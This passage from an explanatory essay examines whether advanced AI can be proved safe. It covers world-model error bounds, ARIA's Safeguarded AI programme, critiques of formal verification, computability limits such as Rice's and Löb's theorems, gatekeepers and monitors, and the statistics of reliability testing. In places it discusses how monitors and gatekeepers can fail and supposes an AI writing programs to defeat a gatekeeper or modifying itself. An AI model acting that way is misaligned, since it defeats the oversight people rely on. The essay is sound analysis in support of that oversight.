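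### What a proof is worth when the model may be wrong

Under the framework, if the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a system proved to meet its specification for n steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. A step on the island is one second, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time supports a guarantee of less than 17 minutes, with only about 37% confidence. For 99% confidence over a year, e would have to be about three in ten billion.

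The actual risk may be lower than the formula implies, because many errors in a model are harmless. But the formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays below e whatever happened in earlier steps. If people know only the overall error rate for each step, the cautious estimate is 1 − ne, which is 0 in this example.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. That makes each proof easier, but renewal alone doesn't make the whole period safer. If each proof covers 100 steps and guarantees safety with a probability of about 0.905, ten proofs in a row guarantee it with a probability of 0.905¹⁰, which is about 0.37 again. Renewal helps if somebody corrects the model between proofs.

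Someone also has to estimate e. For the island, engineers could use years of records, so even this proof rests partly on statistics. Their estimate might be wrong if the controller is good at finding unusual plans, because such plans may put the grid in conditions the records don't cover.

### People as a set of possibilities

The island's model describes customers only by the limits on what they can do, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in general in a similar way. They doubt that anyone could build an accurate and easily understood model of human behaviour, since such a model would amount to an AGI. Instead, the world model can give each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to check the specification against all of them.

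This avoids assuming more than anyone knows, but the set has to be wide enough to include what people really do, and a wider set leaves fewer systems that can pass. Suppose that the island's battery can shift the frequency by at most 0.1 each second, and that cautious engineers let d go up to 0.15. The model now allows customers to push the frequency by 0.15 in the same direction every second. The deviation then grows by at least 0.05 each second and exceeds 0.2 in the fifth. No controller can pass this test, even though real customers might never behave that way.

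Safety is much harder to prove for an AI system that talks to people. Someone could respond to an accurate weather forecast by doing something terrible, and if the model used in the proof counts that response as possible, the forecasting system can't be proved safe. Engineers can limit the model to reasonable responses, but the proof then assumes, without establishing it, that people will respond only in those ways.

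### "Do no harm to society"

Each of the three parts was easy to write down for the island, but they are much harder to write down if the specification is that an AI system must do no harm to society.

The specification needs a definition of harm, and the framework paper offers one in an appendix. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a company's AI manager automates a woman's job, and her welfare falls from 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI harmed her if the default is her old job, at 0.6, but not if it is the usual outcome for people in her trade, say 0.35. The mathematics doesn't determine which default is right. For a whole society, the definition also needs a single scale for comparing outcomes, and people don't agree on one. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition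 a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Designers could specify something measurable instead of harm, such as the unemployment rate, but a capable system could then lower it by creating millions of pointless jobs. The system could instead learn the specification from human behaviour, but most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, and collecting more of the same data doesn't always show which is right.

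The world model would have to include markets, elections and other AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that people can model social systems precisely. The later framework paper, which they also signed, makes a more modest claim: designers can use very strong models for sensors but "will not be able to use that rigour" for social phenomena. By the formula, a model of society with a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day would have about a 2.6% chance of staying right for the ten years a proof covered. The 0.1% is only an illustration, because nobody has a defensible figure for e in a model of society.

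Even with a perfect specification and model, proving that an action is safe would be hard. The island's proof was short because a single number, the deviation, measured all the danger. Nobody knows of a number like that for a society. Without one, the verifier may have to check possibilities separately, and even 50 people with two choices each have about 10¹⁵ combinations of choices. There are also mathematical limits on what any verifier can decide. If the verifier can't find a proof, it has to block the action, so a system with this specification might be unable to do anything.

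Tegmark and Omohundro, quoted in Downes's summary of their paper, say there are many easier problems to solve, such as secure infrastructure, before anyone worries about how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Such devices would be valuable, but building them falls far short of proving that an AI system is safe for society.

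### Bengio's probabilistic version

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes that an AI system learn many possible world models rather than one. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a neural network estimates the probability that each model is true given the data. Before the system acts, it estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, taking all these models into account.

A simple bound follows from the rules of probability. The overall probability of harm is the average over theories, weighted by how probable they are:

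P(harm | D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | T)

Every term in the sum is at least 0, so the true theory's term can't exceed the total. If the true theory has weight w, the real probability of harm is at most P(harm | D) / w. For example, if P(harm | D) is 0.001 and w is 0.1, the real probability is at most 0.01.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so a cautious system could look at the worst theory that is still plausible. Suppose there are three:

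| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.005, which some people might accept. A system that checks the risk under every theory with a probability of at least 0.01 would not act, because theory C gives a 50% chance of disaster.

This method suits a complicated world better than a hand-built model does, and it can represent doubt about which model is right. But it still requires someone to define harm, and its bound depends on the true theory being among the candidates and having a reasonable weight. If that weight is zero, there is no bound. The neural network also only approximates the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to approach the right answer as it gets more computing power, and they suggest estimating the remaining error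 by sampling. But their scale puts verifiers that are right only in the limit at level 6 or 7, below the level they require for a strong guarantee.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both papers, and Omohundro replied in detail. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80% unchanged.

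Omohundro answered that engineers already build bridges that stand for centuries, because they have precise models and know when those models apply. An AI could prove that its bridge follows the same design rules. This is a good reply to the claim that models can only be rough and short-lived, but it is less convincing if the designer is hostile, since someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and wants better ones.

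He also conceded that nobody can prevent all physical failures. He thought people could instead put accurate limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they cause. This aim is sensible but much weaker than Tegmark's stated goal of making harm physically impossible.

Researchers disagree about whether a safety proof can rely on today's physics. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro thinks that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that the remaining mysteries concern things like black holes and the early universe. The framework paper suggests adding a clause to the specification that keeps the system inside the conditions where physicists trust their theories. Omohundro is probably right about the fundamental laws, but that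 doesn't help much, because engineers can't calculate how a crowd behaves from particle physics. They have to use approximations, and a model's errors are likely to come from those.

**Incomplete models.** Dickson thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. One example in the framework paper is an AI system that checks whether a DNA sequence is safe to make. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit of what was possible at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

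Omohundro replied that he has something much simpler in mind. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an official body, and the proof would only have to show that nobody can bypass this check. That would be useful, and the proof would not have to cover any biology. But the official body would still have to decide which sequences are safe without a proof. The objection also still applies to the framework paper's more ambitious example, in which the AI itself verifies that the risk from a sequence is low.

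Even a perfect model needs data on the starting state of whatever it describes, and that data may be missing. Dickson points to a Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He complains that the framework paper deals with the problem in a footnote. According to the footnote, physics alone can't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which designers must infer from data while allowing for uncertainty.

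Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Without friction, a weight bouncing on a spring keeps the same total energy, which limits how far it can move. The proof needs only that energy as starting data. The island's grid is similar. It is unclear whether anything like this exists for large neural networks or the people who use them. Omohundro agrees that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but hopes people can prove that it stays within limits.

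**Physical tampering.** Even if a DNA synthesiser comes with a flawless proof, its buyer can't tell whether the machine in her laboratory is the one the proof describes, or whether someone has altered a circuit. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet knows even less about the system running it. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need constant physical inspection.

Tegmark and Omohundro's partial answer is hardware that detects tampering and immediately erases the secret keys it needs to operate. Dalrymple and colleagues would build larger systems out of simple verified parts like this, from sensors up to processors. The designs are plausible, but they don't yet remove the need for trust. One open problem listed in Ammann's 2026 plan is how to give a regulator good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of her.

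Dickson also predicted that AI would help with the proofs but not much with the models and specifications, at least until it was too late. Omohundro called the timing "our biggest challenge".

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the framework paper, likes formal verification and maintains a popular tool for testing software. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that some of its supporters overstate what it can do.

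He first objects that even a small modern AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store these parameters with limited precision. In most programming languages, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly larger than 0.3. A proof that treats the numbers as exact may therefore not apply to the real system.

The framework can avoid this problem because its verifier can check each output before it is used, without analysing the network. This works well for code with a clear purpose, but if the output is advice to a government, the verifier needs a model of what the government will do with it.

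His next objection is that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather that time went to threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a similar objection in their paper, arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes those assumptions visible, so outsiders can challenge them. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model.

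The point about visible assumptions is right, and having them visible helps a regulator. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker. An AI needs only one working plan to do harm, but a safety proof needs a world model that covers everything relevant that could go wrong. An AI may therefore be dangerous with a much smaller world model than the one needed to prove it safe.

Hatfield-Dodds is scathing about verified DNA, which he says would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro's signature scheme avoids this difficulty.

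Last, he criticizes the idea of using AI only to write verified software, in place of general-purpose AI. He supports writing such software but doesn't believe it can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks the arrangement is unstable, because anyone can repeatedly ask a tool what to do next and feed the answers to a robot. Tegmark hopes verified software can come closer to matching machine learning. He conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a growing share of what the networks have learned and turn it into ordinary, checkable code. But a proof about one piece of software can't stop somebody else from running an unverified agent. To prevent that, Tegmark and Omohundro would need the proof-checking hardware that Russell also proposes.

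### What became of the programme at ARIA

The largest test of these ideas has been a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, first author on the framework paper, designed the programme and set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The programme has £59m and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields like energy under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade the world to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

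In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained AI systems and moved the £18m for that work to the tools. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply most of the skills the programme needed, and that he would probably have turned down every team that applied.

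ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to fast progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can download an equally powerful system without one. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, became its director.

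Ammann made the change official in her thesis of May 2026, where she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient. It will build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. A funding call that ran until July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them.

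ARIA said it changed course because AI progressed too quickly and governments seemed unlikely to agree. It did not cite a failure of the mathematics. Still, the programme gave up the most direct test of its original claim, which was to put AI in charge of physical systems and quantify its safety, though smaller projects in the first phase were allowed to finish. The new plan also relies on AI systems that nobody has proved safe. Ammann lists as an open question whether the leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

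Dalrymple has since said, in *World ‘may not have time’ to prepare for AI safety risks*, that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science to make them reliable is unlikely to arrive in time "given the economic pressure".

### What engineers have verified so far

The best evidence for formal verification comes from ordinary software. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA had professional attackers try to break into vehicles, including a crew-carrying helicopter, that ran verified components. Ammann reports that these components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood the attacks. She also notes that the effort needed for proofs has tended to scale poorly as systems get larger. Even small parts can be laborious to verify. In 2023 chip engineers reported that a computer needed seven and a half hours to prove that one circuit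 divides numbers correctly.

Researchers have also applied formal verification to some physical systems. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-warning system that American aviation authorities have since adopted. The proof assumes that the aircraft respond properly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. Engineers used simulations for much of what the proof didn't cover.

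AI is making the proofs themselves much easier to produce. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write new code along with its proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group is now working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. These results weaken the objection that proofs will always take too much work. They don't answer Dickson's main point, because a messaging app has a fairly clear specification and its world model can leave out most of the world.

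## Do mathematical theorems rule out such proofs?

Some researchers argue that nobody could prove an advanced AI system safe even with a perfect world model and specification. They rely on a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936 about whether a computer program ever finishes running.

### From the halting problem to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to tell which, for every program and every input. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. Anyone could then write a program G that runs H on G's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that G will finish and stops if H predicts that G will run forever. H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist.

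The same limit applies to judging whether AI agents are safe. Let P be any program.

1. Build an agent that runs P internally, where P can't affect anything outside.
2. If P finishes, the agent does something forbidden, such as opening a certain safe. Until then it does nothing else.
3. The agent is therefore harmful if P finishes, and harmless if P doesn't.
4. A method that judged every agent correctly would reveal whether any given P finishes. That would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

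Agents of this kind can be very simple. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the agent passes any realistic test, but nobody can currently prove that it is safe.

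In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed how general the problem is. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. It says that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program's code is under 100 lines long, which is easy to decide, because that concerns how the program is written. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem does cover whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set.

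This also limits what a system of proofs can cover. Suppose a proof system never proves anything false and contains a safety proof for every safe agent. Anyone could then judge an agent by alternating between running it to see if it does harm and searching all possible proofs for one that it is safe. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would give a correct verdict on every agent. Since that is impossible, every reliable proof system lacks a safety proof for some safe agents.

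### Early applications to AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting argument to superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They assume that a superintelligence has a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing the superintelligence would require simulating that program, which they say is infeasible. This argument does not support a claim as broad as the paper's title. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, yet people know a great deal about what the particular programs on it will do.

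Jilk (2016) gives a more general version in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. His agents alternate between acting and observing, and a standard of conduct is a set of acceptable histories of actions and observations. For any standard that rules something out but always leaves the agent an acceptable next action, he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether that agent will always comply.

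Jilk wants researchers to stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about general AI. His theorem doesn't require this, and he acknowledges that a developer could still prove by hand that a particular agent complies. This is easy for an agent that never acts. His practical reasons are more persuasive. The developer would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for a system that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might observe. He also thinks nobody can predict the physical consequences of an agent's actions well enough to prove they will be good.

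Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, gives a different argument that does not depend on Rice's theorem. A proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checks it, the checker needs checking too, and so on without end. He concludes that proof never gives complete certainty, only a probability of correctness that rises with more checking. That is true, but it barely weakens a guarantee that states its confidence level, especially if the checker is a few hundred lines of code that many people have examined.

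Yampolskiy, who later published a survey of impossibility results for AI with Mario Brcic, has also compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He calls it a "perpetual safety machine" because it would have to work every time, forever, while the AI keeps changing and people try to misuse it. The comparison is a good warning about how long safety would have to last, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out any particular design for a safe AI, unlike the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out every design for a perpetual motion machine.

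### Successors and Löb's theorem

An AI system that builds its own successor can't check every action the successor will take, because the successor is supposed to find plans that the original system couldn't. The original system has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this further difficulty in 2013.

Let T be the formal system in which the parent writes its proofs, and suppose that the successor acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the parent would like to prove the following in T, for every action a:

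*If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.*

By *Löb's theorem* (1955), if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. The parent could therefore prove the line above for every action only if T proved that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, which would make T useless.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Now add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. "S is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves S.

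There are several partial solutions, each with a cost:

- **Weaker successors.** The successor can use a weaker formal system, which T can prove sound. Its own successor then needs a weaker one still, so in the simplest version each generation reasons less powerfully than the last.
- **Short proofs.** The successor may rely only on proofs up to a fixed length. There are finitely many of these, so the parent could in principle list them all. Whenever one of them shows that an action is safe, the parent then has that proof too. For any useful length, though, the list is far too long to write out.
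- **A permanent filter.** Jilk suggests making every successor pass its actions through the same filter as the original agent. This restricts successors to the same kinds of inputs and outputs, and he isn't sure that an algorithm could always check that the filter has been installed.
- **Probabilities.** In 2016 researchers at MIRI published an algorithm called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates. Its good properties hold only in the long run, and it is much too slow to use.

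Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed the early attempts in 2015 and still treated the problem as open. It matters most if AI systems approve their own successors without human help. It is less serious if people approve them, because people can reason in a stronger formal system than the AI does. For instance, they can use ordinary set theory to prove that the standard axioms of arithmetic are sound. They have to trust set theory, but most mathematicians already do.

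### Results from 2025 and 2026

Five recent papers extend these limits. All are preprints, which researchers can post before peer review. The papers mostly reuse classical mathematics, so errors are more likely in the conclusions they draw from it than in the mathematics itself.

**Safe, trusted and general.** Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. The result depends on their definitions:

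- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their proof resembles Turing's. It uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will finish. If the AI answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe AI can't answer yes, since that would make its answer false, so the program stops. A human who assumes that the AI is safe can therefore prove that the program finishes. Since the human can solve a problem that the AI can't, the AI isn't an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through a network, and for AI systems that give well-calibrated probabilities.

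The definition of AGI is very demanding. Suppose someone asks an honest woman, "Will you answer no to this question?" She can't truthfully say yes or no, but a bystander can correctly say that she won't answer no. By a similar standard, she would lack general intelligence. The theorem also concerns false claims, so it doesn't show that a capable system must do harm. Panigrahy and Sharan say that all three properties may be achievable under looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice.

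Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a record, x, of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), measures how complicated x is by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan proves that for any reliable formal system and any large enough n, the system can't prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

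To see why, suppose that it could. A short program could then search through all proofs for the first one of this form and output the x in it. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n this total is less than n, so x would have a description shorter than n after all.

Hasan concludes that no formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because a system that can't prove that an output x has complexity above n (K(x) > n) may still be able to prove that x complies with the policy. For example, if the policy only requires the output to begin with a 0, checking the first digit proves compliance, however complex the rest of x is.

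Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run. Each verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. For each of three rules, he asks whether every program that breaks the rule could have a certificate, and whether every program that complies could have one.

| Rule | Every violation | Every compliant program |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
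| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A finite record can show that a program opened the safe, but not that it never will. The other two rules are even harder to check this way. For example, if one version of the report has stopped short, the program may have leaked something or may just be slow.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given reliable rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook. Adding a rule to certify it produces a new rulebook, which fails to certify another safe program.

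These constructions may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. He concludes that hard cases are unusual among ordinary programs but certain to arise among programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Random programs aren't a good stand-in for advanced AI, which might well write programs to defeat the gatekeeper.

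**Self-modification.** In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether safety survives when a system rewrites itself. He represents rewriting as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. He also assumes a technical condition on programs that never output anything. Whether a program's safety status stays the same at the next step then depends only on the program's behaviour, and it stays the same for some programs but not for others. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same.

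A system can have a lasting certificate of safety even if its behaviour keeps changing, though Gumbau Mezquita mistakenly infers otherwise. Consider a heating program that rewrites its daily schedule every night, but can't change a line of code that keeps the target temperature at 25 degrees or less. Its behaviour may never settle, yet one short proof shows that no future version will exceed that limit on the target. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a heating program isn't general. But he defines generality partly as the ability to modify oneself without restriction, so his conclusion leaves open whether a very capable system could have some restrictions on how it modifies itself.

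Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors can't solve the problem, since a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises and then needs a supervisor of its own. This may be true of supervisors that must work out for themselves whether a system is safe, but it isn't true of a supervisor that only checks proofs, which can be far simpler than the system that found them.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concludes that if a system can propose changes that refer to the procedure for judging them, no procedure that always finishes can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Randomising the procedure or hiding it from the system doesn't help. If the number of proposals and the test for each are both limited, checking every proposal does work, but only for what the test measures.

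### What follows for a particular system

The fact that no method works for every system does not mean that no system can be proved safe, although the strongest pessimistic claims make this inference. No algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but x + 2 = 5 is easy to solve. Similarly, Rice's theorem applies to operating systems, but engineers still verified the operating system kernel seL4.

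*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, makes a similar leap when it argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system powerful enough to run any program could still only ever run a calculator program, and people could predict its behavior very well.

A pessimist could make the weaker claim that the AI systems people want are among those without a proof. That may be true, but none of these theorems shows it. Whether it is true depends on how developers build the systems.

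Optimists also make a bad argument from the fact that real computers have finite memory. Strictly speaking, this means Turing's theorem doesn't apply to them, and in principle an algorithm could check every state that a computer can reach. But a computer with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Time limits have a similar drawback. If a program may run for T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in isolation, but Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster in the worst case. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports from unfinished work that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for every case.

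### Choosing systems that can be proved safe

Engineers can choose to build only systems that come with a proof, so they don't have to judge every possible program. Melo and colleagues, writing in *Scientific Reports*, treat this as the main lesson of Rice's theorem. They propose starting with components that have been proved to behave well and combining them only in ways that preserve that property, which would yield an unlimited number of systems with proofs.

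Their simplest design adds a judge function that checks each output of a neural network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default answer. If the network and the judge always finish running, every answer meets the judge's standard, and nobody has to understand the network. The guarantee can fail if the network is part of an agent that runs in a loop, because the agent may never finish and the judge checks each output separately, not their combined effect. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps, but they acknowledge that this only makes alignment possible to check in principle, and that the check may still take far too long. Someone also has to write the judge function, which brings back the problem of specification.

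Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite machine doesn't carry over to all finite machines, and that no algorithm can decide safety for all of them. He is right about the mathematics, but a regulator needs a proof only for the machine under review and whatever it is allowed to become.

*Proof-carrying code* already works on this principle. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Linux has a related mechanism called eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system but rejects any that it can't prove safe. Checkers like these reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows that this is acceptable as long as the checker accepts every program it is required to accept and none that it is required to reject. A program designed to confuse the checker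 still can't run without a proof.

The main objection is that provable systems may be much less capable. Gumbau Mezquita describes how each restriction limits what an AI can do. An AI that must prove every action safe can't take a safe action whose proof is too long. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead misses the long-term consequences, and one cut off from the outside world has little effect on it. If unrestricted systems are much more useful, developers will be tempted to use them instead.

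Nobody knows how large this loss would be for advanced AI. Pérez-Acle measured it for tiny model programs using a very crude rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, so these figures don't show that a large loss is unavoidable.

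Some rules can be enforced with almost no loss. If a monitor can detect and block the forbidden action, any program can run inside it, and the combination is provably safe if the monitor is. A program that was already safe behaves exactly as before, but runs a little more slowly. Even the Goldbach agent becomes provably safe if the lock on the safe rejects its commands, and the proof doesn't require settling the conjecture.

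A monitor can prevent harm only if it detects it in time. Advice that slowly ruins a country's politics is harder to detect than the opening of a safe, and a monitor that blocked everything that might have such an effect would also block a lot of good advice. A monitor also can't enforce a rule like "eventually answer every customer" without changing how some acceptable programs behave, because any deadline it set would cut off programs that would have answered later.

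The theorems rule out a universal safety test and a reliable proof system that can prove every safe program safe. They also prevent an AI from proving, in its own formal system, that everything that formal system proves about safety is true. They don't rule out a proof that one well-chosen AI system meets a precise specification in a stated model of the world. For a society-wide guarantee, finding the right specification and model is a much bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

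## What can tests and safety cases show?

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% if p is more than about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For example, 300 such trials support a bound of 1%, and 3,000 support a bound of 0.1%.

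Testing a system until it has a long enough record without failures works well for modest safety goals but very badly for ambitious ones. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Russell puts the acceptable risk of human extinction at no more than one in 100 million. To support that figure in the same way, humanity would have to survive the transition to transformative AI 300 million times in a row.

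### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

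Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion about testing that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

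Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to under 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

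Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who has no initial opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

An observer could be more confident if she had good reasons to trust the program before the test, such as the developers' record. Without such reasons, if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes in a row still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants even odds that a system will last a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand. She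 has to be nearly that confident before the test, because a thousand hours without failure would add almost no evidence.

Engineers have also tried having several teams write the same program independently, so that a majority vote can overrule any version that goes wrong. If three versions each failed on one in 1,000 inputs, and their failures were independent, all three would fail on only one input in a billion. Experiments found a much smaller improvement than this, partly because some inputs are hard for every team.

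Regulators approve aircraft software anyway. The limit of one failure in a billion hours does not cover software faults. For software, certifiers look mainly at how developers did their work, including whether they tested every condition in the code that can change a decision. This is very expensive, and its benefits are hard to measure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". But Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

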